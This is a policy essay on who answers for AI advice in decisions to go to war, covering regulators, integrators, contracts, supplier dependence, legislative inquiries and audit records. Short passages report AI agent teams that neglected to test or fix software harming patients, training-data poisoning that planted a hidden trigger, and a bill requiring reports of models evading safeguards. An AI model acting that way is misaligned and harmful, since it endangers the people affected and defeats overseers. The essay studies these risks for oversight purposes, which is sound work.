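Erskine argues that the state's political and military leaders and its relevant executive and legislative bodies remain responsible for a decision to use force, and that advice from an AI system does not transfer or reduce that responsibility. She warns that leaders may come to believe, wrongly, that the machine can bear responsibility for them, and may be more willing to use force as a result. She calls this the risk of "misplaced responsibility" and recommends that governments state explicitly where responsibility lies.

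She also proposes other measures to support the statement. Designers should avoid making decision-support systems seem human, and should build in reminders of the systems' limits and of the user's responsibility. States should adopt "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", which are extra duties about whether, when and how to use such systems in deciding on war. These are all proposals, while the accountability clause in the American memorandum of June 2026 is in force but is too narrow to serve the same purpose.

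Assaad and Williams largely agree with Erskine. They write that if the false Soviet alarm of 1983 had led to an attack, liability would ultimately have rested with whoever made the final decision. They also think people describe AI in human terms to escape liability. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* goes further, arguing that institutions create any accountability gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that it is not inherent in the technology.

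These replies are convincing about the leader's decision to fight. A president who starts a war on the basis of a forecast has chosen to treat it as sufficient, and cannot pass responsibility for that choice to the software. Restating this would take almost no effort, but it would be less useful for explaining why the forecast failed. If the president asked good questions, waited as long as possible and received false assurances about the model's record, the president would still owe the public an explanation. But most of the blame would belong to whoever gave the assurances, and a rule that leaders are responsible does not identify that person. Assaad and Williams point to "chain of responsibility" models, which are used to trace a system from design to deployment and find where it failed.

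So Erskine's position and Sienknecht's are easier to combine than they first appear. Leaders can answer for going to war while named officials answer for the quality and use of the system, and neither duty reduces the other. Where they really disagree is on whether any blame is left over once investigators have examined everyone's conduct. Sometimes there may be, if every participant took reasonable care and the model still failed. But governments have also made reasonable mistakes with human intelligence, and people have not usually concluded that someone must be guilty. (The state's own legal responsibility is a separate matter.)

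### What a nuclear regulator can do

Assaad and Williams suggest that states might set up an independent regulator to ensure that experts properly review the safety of decision-support systems and that governments act on the findings. They think it could draw on the controls for hazardous technologies such as nuclear power. They do not specify the regulator's powers, but it could have many that an advisory board lacks, as existing nuclear regulators do.

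In the United States, a company cannot run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission keeps inspectors at the plants. Unlike an advisory board, which can only make recommendations, it can fine operators and order a reactor to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

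A comparable AI regulator could refuse to license a forecasting model for decisions on war until its developers had tested it on suitable cases. It could also inspect the agency that used the model, and withdraw the licence if analysts had stopped checking the output. This would happen before a crisis, so it would not slow the cabinet down. The regulator would judge the tool and leave the decision on war to the government, much as the nuclear commission licenses a reactor without approving each movement of the control rods.

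Governments have been more reluctant to give regulators such powers over their own military work. The commission does not license American nuclear weapons plants. Congress created a separate Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for those plants in 1988. The board can investigate and make recommendations but cannot close a plant, though the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. The board is a more realistic model than the commission for AI in decisions on war. Ministers might accept a duty to give reasons, at least to a legislative committee with security clearance, long before they accept an official who can switch off their intelligence software.

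Even a strong regulator could not stop a president from consulting an unlicensed model. The leader could also use a licence as another excuse, perhaps a better one than an advisory opinion.

### Bodies that already exist

No state is publicly known to have created the oversight body that Sienknecht describes, or a regulator for AI in decisions to use force. The nearest examples are committees with narrower tasks. In Erskine's report, Sarah Logan cites a finding by Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security that many of the country's intelligence agencies have been setting up AI governance boards. The agencies are attentive to ethical use and are trying to limit bias by placing AI within legal and ethical frameworks. Logan wants them to discuss accuracy as well, including what a model misses because of the languages and sources in its training data, which is closer to what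 a cabinet would need to know.

Britain's defence ministry has had an AI ethics panel with members from universities, industry, civil society and the ministry itself, a mix fairly close to Sienknecht's list. In 2022 the ministry described the panel as advisory, with no formal decision-making power. France's defence ethics committee also only advises. In the United States, the 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, required national security agencies to have AI governance boards of senior officials. Agencies may have kept these boards. None of these bodies is tasked with answering for AI advice on whether to go to war.

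### A lesson from teams of AI agents

Some experimental evidence suggests that giving one participant responsibility for safety helps, but the participants were AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the same tasks among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

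Across five of Anthropic's Claude models, software built by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than software built by a team of agents. The gap varied greatly. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model, it was 59 points on this task but only 3 on a task that involved keeping misinformation out of news recommendations.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system and, when they found it would harm patients, less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery of the harm and attempted repairs, the gap fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

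On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety or making agents report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead helped more, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The lead could change any file in the project, whoever had written it.

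This applies most directly to governments that use teams of AI agents to prepare assessments or plans, as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy encourages. They could easily assign one agent to check the whole product, but a person would still have to answer for the result.

The findings carry over to human officials only by analogy. Officials worry about their careers, hold grudges and know things that they don't write down, while each of these teams consisted of copies of one model. But people also diffuse responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85 per cent of participants who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too. If officials behave like the agents, Erskine's restatement of responsibility may not be enough, and an oversight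 body without authority over anyone's work may not be either. In a further test on business proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command improved the work of teams using an older Claude model, but that lead had explicit authority over the teams.

Safety is also harder to define in a decision on war. In the hospital task, treating more patients was always safer, and the only cost was money. Before a war, a false warning or a missed threat can end in disaster. An official serving as safety lead would therefore need the power to hold back an assessment that overstated or understated the threat.

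## What must be settled before a system is bought and installed?

An official who is accountable for an AI system needs to know how the supplier trained it, and needs the power to test it and delay its use. A government can get both most easily before it signs a contract, because later the supplier has less reason to agree and staff may already rely on the software.

### Developers, integrators and users

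*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people involved in an AI system for decisions on war into three groups. Developers build the model. Integrators, who include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and interface designers, fit it into the organisation. Users are the ministers, commanders and advisers who read its output. A few very experienced people belong to more than one group.

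Ideally, integrators start work before the model exists. Suppose a ministry wants software that estimates the probability of an attack. An integrator would ask what counts as an attack, what period the estimate should cover, who will see it and what they will do if it is 60 per cent. The developers need those answers to choose the data. Once the developers have built and tested the model, the integrators connect it to the existing process, check that it adds something to the intelligence already available, and train the users. They then maintain it and plan for its eventual shutdown.

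Integration failures are older than AI. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues treat this as a failure of integration because better user training might have prevented it. A navy can find out that its code has failed when the enemy acts on its messages, but a government that attacks a neighbour because of a forecast usually never learns whether the neighbour would have invaded. Integrators therefore can't count on experience to expose a bad system.

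### What goes wrong at the middle link

Integrators are easy to overlook when they do their job well. The summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in discussing how systems work together.

Integrators also have much less power than the people they serve. An integrator on a temporary contract may have to tell a minister that a system is unfit for the minister's purpose. The minister can overrule or dismiss the integrator, and Müller and colleagues fear that many will keep quiet. An integrator's silence can leave a fault in every forecast the system makes, not just the one bad forecast that an analyst lets through when afraid to object.

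Testing is difficult because a government might have only a handful of senior users who read a forecast of war, and some of them will leave after the next election. A software company can show two versions of a screen to thousands of customers and compare the results.

Users and developers also want different things. In a 2003 experiment with planning software for the US military, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a plan and avoided the tool's richer but more complex method. Ministers will probably want simplicity too. If a model estimates the chance of attack at between 30 and 70 per cent, an integrator has to decide whether the screen shows that range or just "50 per cent", which would hide the uncertainty.

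Users sometimes skip the integrators. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The encryption worked, but the officials accidentally included a journalist because one of their phones had stored the wrong number for a contact. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger, but only if they had been consulted. If an official AI system is slow and full of warnings, a minister may likewise ask a public chatbot, which is just as easy to open as Signal.

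### The ten pillars

Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" for integrators, adapted from earlier work on ethics in mathematics. They apply the pillars to a hypothetical government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about war.

| Pillar | What an integrator would ask | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Should the government use a language model for this at all? | Compare it with an in-house model and with the current process |
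| Diversity and perspectives | Does the model suit this country and these users? | Investigate its origins and the users' technical skills |
| Handling data and development | What did it learn from, and could someone have planted text? | Find out what is known about the training data |
| Data manipulation and output inference | How much can further training correct? | Have people check the output |
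| Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution | Can it be reliable and still easy to use? | Add safeguards without driving users to the public version |
| Communication and documentation | What must staff record and tell users? | Log everything that goes in and comes out |
| Falsifiability and feedback loops | How would anyone know its advice was wrong? | Demand evidence that people can verify, and slow down exchanges with an adversary's AI |
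| Explainability and safe AI | What did it leave out of its reasoning? | Check its output with separate software, and watch for supplier updates |
| Technical artefacts and processes have politics | Whose interests might it favour? | Avoid models from hostile countries |
| Emergency response strategies | What happens if it fails? | Install a central off switch, require several independent human checks, and plan compensation for a mistaken attack |

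The list is useful because it makes people ask whether to use the system before they ask how. But it sets no standard for the answers. A ministry could investigate a model's training data, learn almost nothing and install the model anyway. An integrator hired to install a system is also badly placed to recommend against it, so someone outside the project should probably decide whether to use it.

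The developers of the main American off-the-shelf models publish long reports on capabilities and safety tests. Müller and colleagues therefore overstate the case for these models when they say that off-the-shelf models come with practically no documentation. But the reports include little about the training data, and a ministry can't learn from them how well a model would judge a particular adversary.

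Their recommendations are mostly about integrators. Governments should treat integration as a safety-critical job, give integrators contracts and standing that reflect this, and require them all to be trained at the start. Governments should also set minimum standards for integrators' work and rules on who is accountable when something goes wrong, ideally compatible with those of allies. Integrators and users should hold regular discussions during installation and for as long as the system is in use. A shorter version in the policy report compiled by Erskine also includes developers in these discussions and recommends guidance on how to hire integrators.

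Continuing contact is the most valuable of these measures, because a developer may change a model without knowing that a warning office depends on the old behaviour, and the office may not learn of the change. Müller and colleagues' scheme is still a proposal, and they admit that universities teach very little of what integrators need, partly because nobody has settled what the courses should contain. Britain's 2024 directive on military AI and Australian defence guidelines have begun to give integrators some attention, though neither sets rules for decisions on war.

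### A minimal standard for governance

Good integrators can't do much in a ministry that has no established way of managing AI. Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for military organisations, adapted from the private sector. He argues that adopting one can build a culture of accountability, in which staff combine technical knowledge with the judgement to apply contested ideas such as "fair" or "safe", which people may agree a system should be while disagreeing about what that requires.

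In his brief for the report compiled by Erskine, he keeps the standard minimal because he thinks even a sparsely specified programme may have value, and an inefficient one could slow a state's decisions enough to weaken deterrence. He also doubts that technical explanations of opaque models will solve the problem of accountability. That seems right, since even a perfect explanation of a model's forecast would not establish who should have questioned it. A defence ministry that followed his advice would need a standing governance programme and regular red-team exercises to look for blind spots that AI has introduced.

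The best-known civilian framework of this kind is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) expects that military programmes could meet its own governance test by following standards such as NIST's. Applied to a system that warns of invasion, the four functions might work like this:

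- Govern: the ministry names the official who is responsible for the system and can suspend it.
- Map: staff write down which decisions the warnings feed into and who receives them.
- Measure: testers count missed attacks and false alarms separately.
- Manage: the responsible official decides what to do about the known faults, which may mean not using the system.

None of this is demanding, and a ministry could do most of it in a few weeks. But the ministry would have to repeat the work, because a system that was ready at installation "can become 'un-ready' later" (*Rethinking Technological Readiness*).

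A bank that ignores a voluntary standard may face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, but a defence ministry working in secret faces few of these. A standard borrowed from the private sector may therefore have less effect in a ministry unless a statute or an outside inspector backs it. Osoba's standard has no such backing, and no government has publicly adopted it for decisions on war.

### What the contract should say

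In the report compiled by Erskine, Deeks suggests putting some of these requirements into contracts. She recommends that Australia's defence department consider making contractors give it good visibility into a system's data sets, training process and limitations.

How a warning model is trained affects what its warnings mean. Suppose a developer trained one to treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The model would do best by issuing a warning whenever the chance of attack exceeded one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. That threshold may be sensible for deciding where to point a satellite, but a minister who took a warning to mean that an attack was likely would be badly misled, and the display might not reveal the mistake.

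According to SIPRI (2026), states' legal obligations and policy commitments on military AI require their procurement authorities to ask whether and why they need a capability, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and maintain clear lines of responsibility. SIPRI finds it difficult to establish how states are carrying out these commitments as they adapt their procurement to AI. Some states are moving to more iterative procurement, in which they buy and adjust systems in stages. This suits software that changes often, but it requires a ministry to approve many small decisions instead of one large one.

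Deeks's terms would be stronger with a clause on updates. Suppliers often change their language models, so a test in March is weak evidence about the version running in September. A contract could require notice of every change and let the government keep the tested version during a crisis. It could also give investigators access to the supplier's records after a failure, which the company may otherwise withhold as trade secrets.

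### Data that agencies cannot inspect

Sarah Logan's work suggests that intelligence agencies may struggle to get the first of Deeks's terms. In the report compiled by Erskine, she argues that companies dominate the collection of data for language models and have little commercial reason to cooperate with the agencies. The agencies can't easily acquire enough data to build their own models. They also can't easily examine a vendor's data to judge whether it is credible or whether an outsider has tampered with it.

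The Pentagon may have enough buying power to insist that an AI developer disclose the sources of its training data, but Australia probably doesn't. A developer with hundreds of millions of customers can do without one agency's business, and copyright lawsuits give it another reason to keep those sources private.

Even with full access, no agency could read all the training text for a large model, which runs to trillions of words. Analysts could search it, check its sources and measure how much is in an adversary's language, but finding planted text would be much harder. Müller and colleagues imagine someone creating millions of web pages containing the words "never attack country X", but an attacker might need far fewer. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models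 of up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that an adversary could steer advice on war with so few documents.

Logan wants Australia to decide whether its agencies will buy language models, build them or do both. Building a model would give an agency control over the data, but the model would almost certainly be less capable than the best commercial ones. Logan also recommends common procurement guidelines across the intelligence sector and a testing ground where agencies could try tools before choosing them.

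A cheaper compromise is to buy a model and have it work from the agency's own reports, citing each one it uses. Analysts could then check its claims without seeing the training data, but they still couldn't tell whether that data had led the model to give more weight to one government's threats than to another's.

### Dependence on a few companies

A ministry that negotiates good terms may still depend on the supplier. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that this dependence could limit a state's freedom to decide whether to use force. A few companies, most of them American, control much of what AI needs: data, computing power, connections, skilled workers and, increasingly, energy. By one estimate she cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure market. In 2024 Australia agreed to an A$2 billion partnership with Amazon for a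 cloud to store its top-secret military and intelligence information.

Hammond-Errey thinks companies could use this position in three ways. They could coerce governments by withdrawing or threatening to withdraw a service, influence them through their role in making policy, or offer them incentives. Smaller states have fewer alternatives.

Her main example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's armed forces have relied on since Russia's invasion in 2022. The service had disruptions at key moments, and Ukraine had reason to worry that it might stop. SpaceX later signed a contract with the Pentagon to supply it, which made the arrangement more traditional. She also describes how Microsoft blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

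These cases show that companies can affect how a state fights or how an institution works, but neither shows a company changing a government's decision to start a war. The email case also points to the US government as a source of pressure, because it imposed the sanctions. An Australian government that wanted to stay out of an American war might have more to fear from what American law could make Amazon do than from Amazon's own views.

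Dependence on a supplier could favour restraint, since the supplier might refuse to help with an unlawful attack. But it could just as easily refuse to help a country defend itself, and no one elected by the country's citizens would make either decision.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes designing military systems so that the state can replace one company's model with another's. It points out that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on commercial models. Each new model needs fresh tests and new instructions for its users, and a state that switched during a crisis would rely on a system its staff hardly knew. Replaceability is still a sensible condition to set before buying. It also makes it harder for any supplier to impose its own limits, as Anthropic found in 2026.

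### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier AI, including Anthropic. Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then called for new contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop two restrictions on its Claude models, which Gabriela Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, describes as safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and use in fully autonomous weapons.

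The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a contractor should not have a say in military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both had a point. It would be strange for a general to need a company's permission during an operation, but "any lawful use" allows a great deal because American policy doesn't ban any particular autonomous weapon.

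On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label used to exclude suppliers whose products could endanger national security. His department issued the designation in early March, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

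Meanwhile, the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The dispute was still unresolved in October.

The president's order came one day before the attack on Iran, and the military's Maven system was still using Claude about three months into the war, according to Jack Shanahan. So the government still depended on a product from a supplier it had labelled a security risk.

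### Do a company's terms count as a safeguard?

A company can enforce its terms of use against a state customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Few government ethics boards have the power to cut off a service. But the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, much as the Pentagon turned to other companies in May 2026.

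Companies can also change their own rules. Erskine and Miller describe three that did so as they moved closer to the armed forces. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept one on developing or using weapons. Google removed its commitment not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Meta's public policy still prohibits military uses of its Llama models, but Meta has let defence companies adapt the models under looser terms. The firms justified these changes by citing national security and competition with China. Erskine and Miller point out that the firms also had strong commercial reasons.

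A company's limits on how its model is used are also hard to enforce. The company may not be able to see what officials ask the model on a top-secret network. If it did discover a forbidden use, its main remedy would be to withdraw the service, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

Terms of use are a weak safeguard in general, and the ones in this dispute are hardly a safeguard at all for decisions on war. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions covered advice to a president on whether to attack another country. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might prevent some forms of automated self-defence, but it would not restrict decision support. The phrase "lawful operational use" doesn't help either if the government's own lawyers decide that a war is lawful.

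Some people want companies to make their limits harder to abandon. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, one person's proposal for Google, would create a seven-seat review body, with two seats for the company's cloud business. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days. Google could dissolve it only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings that the company had broken its rules. These conditions would at least make a change of policy visible, although the body would still belong to a company that profits from the contracts.

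A legislature should set the limits on what a state may do with AI. A statute would apply to every supplier, so a ministry couldn't escape it by switching models. Voters could also remove the legislators who wrote it. Ramos similarly argues that democracies need institutions to oversee powerful technologies. Companies should still be free to refuse work, and they are the best source of information on where their models fail. Until legislatures act, though, a company's refusal may be the only outside limit.

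### The October 2026 Senate bill

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would use the Pentagon's buying power to get more of that information. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it in October 2026. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions, and would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules.

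The companies would have to describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also disclose suspected break-ins and sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour after learning that it was material.

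This would give the Pentagon some of the knowledge of a system's limits that Deeks wants, and keep that knowledge up to date after the sale. But the bill is mainly about security. A model that consistently exaggerated the chance of an attack might never trigger a report, because it would not have been stolen and would have followed its instructions. The threshold would also leave out a small forecasting company with a $20 million contract, even if its warnings went straight to the joint chiefs. None of the duties Vincent describes would restrict what the Pentagon may use a model for.

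## Can legislatures, inspectors and inquiries see how the decision was made?

A government that gets full information from its AI suppliers may still keep it from everyone else. In a democracy, several institutions outside the cabinet can review a decision to go to war. Legislatures may vote on it, intelligence committees and inspectors-general can read the secret papers, courts occasionally hear a challenge, and a public inquiry may follow years later. They all depend on records that the executive made and mostly controls.

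### What each reviewer can see

Legislatures have the most power because they can sometimes stop a war before it starts. On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons voted by 412 to 149 to support the invasion of Iraq. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) accepted that Britain could still have stayed out if the vote had gone the other way. In August 2013 MPs rejected strikes on Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron complied. But in 2016 the government decided not to turn the convention of holding a vote into law, and in April 2018 Theresa May's government bombed Syrian targets without a vote.

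The War Powers Resolution, which is in force in the United States, requires the president to disclose little about intelligence. The president's 48-hour report to Congress must give the circumstances, the legal authority and the likely scope and duration of the fighting. It need not explain how advisers assessed the threat, so a truthful report could omit any mention of an AI forecast. The president must also end the fighting after 60 days, with up to 30 more to withdraw, unless Congress has authorised it. Presidents have often avoided this deadline. Congress can order an earlier end, but it failed to override President Trump's vetoes of resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

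Intelligence committees can read material that other legislators never see. In July 2004, sixteen months after the Iraq war began, the US Senate's committee concluded that most of the main judgements in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons went further than the intelligence justified. Before a war, the committees rely mainly on what the intelligence agencies tell them.

Inspectors-general can demand documents from the agencies they oversee, as the Pentagon's did when he investigated Douglas Feith's alternative intelligence on Iraq. American presidents can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can also compel officials to give evidence, but the law largely bars the office from examining ministers' own actions. The inspector could therefore examine how an agency produced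 a forecast, but not whether the cabinet was right to rely on it.

Courts seldom examine the evidence for a war. American judges usually dismiss lawsuits over the use of force because they raise political questions or because the person suing has no standing. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments, but the ruling does not address whether the intelligence behind a deployment is sound.

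### The Iraq Inquiry

The fullest public review of a decision for war is the British inquiry into Iraq. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it on 15 June 2009, and it covered the period from summer 2001 to July 2009. Its committee studied more than 150,000 documents from the time and heard witnesses until 2011, according to The National Archives' *The Iraq Inquiry*. The 2.6-million-word report (MPR News, *Iraq inquiry chief*, 2016) came out on 6 July 2016, seven years after the announcement and thirteen years after the invasion.

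The committee read intelligence assessments, legal advice, Tony Blair's private notes to President Bush and the minutes of 26 cabinet meetings that mentioned Iraq. It could therefore compare what ministers told the public with what their advisers had told them. Intelligence analysts had consistently estimated that Iraq would need at least five years after sanctions ended or stopped working to make enough material for a nuclear weapon. They had found no credible evidence that Iraq was secretly passing such technology to terrorists. The Inquiry concluded that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat.

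The Iraq Inquiry found that military action in March 2003 was not a last resort, because there were still alternatives. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, weapons inspectors expected more cooperation, and most members of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue. The inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal. Chilcot (2016) said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could decide that.

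The papers also showed that the government had largely committed itself long before the formal decision. In July 2002 Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Only officials in Blair's office saw the note before he sent it, and he did not send a copy to the defence secretary. The Inquiry identified eleven points at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy. By the time MPs voted, the troops were in place and the invasion was two days away. If AI had influenced British policy, it would probably have done so in those earlier months, when Parliament had nothing to vote on.

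The Inquiry could not answer every question, even with 150,000 documents. Officials took minutes at only some of Blair's small meetings. The legal case for war required Blair to be satisfied that Iraq had committed further breaches of a Security Council resolution, and on 15 March 2003 his office confirmed in a brief letter that he was. The Inquiry found no other formal record of this decision and could not establish his precise grounds for it.

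The Inquiry took so long partly because officials argued over publishing Blair's messages to Bush, and partly because the committee let people respond to criticism before it published. Two other reviews were quicker, but they had narrower questions or less access to the papers. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) appeared less than four months after the invasion. Lord Butler's review of the intelligence took just over five months in 2004, according to dates in the National Archives catalogue.

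Some reforms came before the Inquiry reported. Butler had criticised the informality of Blair's decision-making, and Blair agreed that small groups planning military operations would in future meet as formal cabinet committees. In 2010 Cameron created a National Security Council, in which ministers meet with the heads of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The defence ministry's handbook on reasonable challenge followed the Inquiry. These reforms are mostly matters of practice, so a prime minister in a hurry could bypass them.

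The Chilcot Inquiry could not punish anyone. Tony Blair accepted responsibility "in full" for the decision to go to war in Iraq in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), nine years after leaving office.

### Secret government and opaque software

Chilcot's committee would have found an opaque AI forecast harder to trace than the intelligence it read, and secrecy adds to the difficulty. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) examines the two problems together. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps most people from learning that a government used an AI system. The inner box is the software, which even an official with every clearance may be unable to explain.

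*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Deeks's account of how this weakens each check. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they won't know which reports to investigate. They also may not be keen to ask, since both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

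Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law governing high-risk national security AI. The executive would have to report on such systems much as it does on covert action, and notify Congress of certain decisions much as it does under the War Powers Resolution. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert board with access to classified information, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. These all remain proposals. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to take formal decisions.

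Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, supports more reporting but doubts it would be easy to arrange. Notification laws are written for distinct events, such as sending troops, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. She also questions whether legislators have the expertise to judge what they receive.

Congress could avoid the first difficulty by attaching the duty to the decision instead of the system. Whenever a president reported the start of hostilities, a classified annex could list each AI output that was a principal basis for a factual claim in the report. The list would usually be short. Compiling it would be possible only if analysts had labelled the outputs when passing them to more senior officials, which the United States no longer explicitly requires.

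Patel suggested publishing summaries of the annual inventories of high-impact AI that the 2024 memorandum required agencies to compile. Those inventories were secret by default, and the duty to compile them appears to have ended with the memorandum. She points out that the government has published redacted opinions of its secret surveillance court, so it can probably disclose more about AI than it says it can.

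### Can evidence replace an explanation?

Democracies are used to holding officials to account through documents, such as the more than 500 in the Truman presidential library on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. An AI system leaves no comparable record of its reasoning that people can read. Many researchers have tried to make models' reasoning explainable, but Logan (2026) argues that accountability does not require this. Criminal courts already assign responsibility without complete certainty for events they did not observe.

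Logan's example is the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sat from 1993 to 2017. The Nuremberg prosecutors had the captured archives of the Nazi state, but prosecutors at the later tribunal often had no such records, so they turned to technologies that the judges did not fully understand. She draws three lessons from how the judges dealt with those technologies.

One method is corroboration. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, survivors described mass executions. Aerial photographs, examinations of the graves, and shell casings and tissue residue at some of the sites supported their accounts, so no single technique had to be beyond doubt. Logan suggests checking an AI system's output against several other sources in a decision on war.

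Another safeguard is letting people challenge the evidence behind a decision. In the Popović case, defence experts attacked both the DNA matching that prosecutors had used to identify victims and the qualifications of the people who had done it. The judges found that the challenge had only made the DNA evidence more convincing. A government could similarly give the same question to competing AI systems and have people argue about the results.

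The third lesson concerns authentication, or establishing where evidence came from. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth but would not let anyone discuss in court how it had obtained them. The judges admitted the images anyway because they trusted the source. Logan would apply authentication to AI by tracing who had held and altered a model's training data.

Her argument is persuasive about explanations. The judges did not need to understand every step of a DNA test, and a minister or an inquiry need not understand every calculation in a model. Investigators can also rerun a model without a particular piece of evidence, which they can't do with a person. Chilcot's committee, for example, couldn't rerun the intelligence assessments of 2002 without their least reliable sources. Suppose a model gave an 80 per cent chance of attack, and investigators had the same version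 and the same inputs. If they ran it again without one intercepted call and the forecast fell to 30 per cent, they would know that the warning had depended heavily on that call.

The test would have to be repeatable, though. The supplier may have retired the model, or the databases the model searched may have changed. Many models also give different answers to the same question, so investigators would need to run the test many times. They would also learn only what the forecast depended on, not whether it was reasonable.

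The analogy with the tribunal is weaker for forecasts than for past events. Investigators can dig up a mass grave, and they could have found Iraq's weapons if they had existed. An invasion that an adversary may have been planning often leaves no such physical evidence, particularly if the state that feared it attacked first. Corroboration can then show that the government had good reason to expect an invasion, but not that one was coming.

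The tribunal also had independent judges and defence lawyers whose job was to find faults in the evidence, whereas a cabinet may have neither. The satellite images are a worrying precedent because a government that vouched for its own secret model would be asking the public to trust the party under investigation. Logan acknowledges that companies could also prevent a proper challenge by claiming trade secrets.

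Even with good evidence, a court also needs a legal rule that connects a person to the harm. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that AI targeting software in Gaza has exposed a dangerous gap in accountability. They want judges to adapt the existing rules on commanders' responsibility and on assisting a crime. Leaders who start a war based on a bad forecast are even less likely to face a court, so Logan's methods would mostly help inquiries and legislative committees.

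### What the record should contain

To corroborate, challenge or rerun an AI assessment, investigators need more than the page that reached the minister. Eight items would cover most of what they want to know.

| Item | What investigators could find out | Nearest public duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Whether anyone had tested the version in use | The Pentagon's traceability principle, in general terms |
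| Inputs | Whether a source was false, old or missing | US intelligence analysts must describe their sources |
| Prompts | Whether staff asked leading questions | General public-records laws, at best |
| Outputs, including rejected ones | Whether staff kept asking until they got a welcome answer | General public-records laws, at best |
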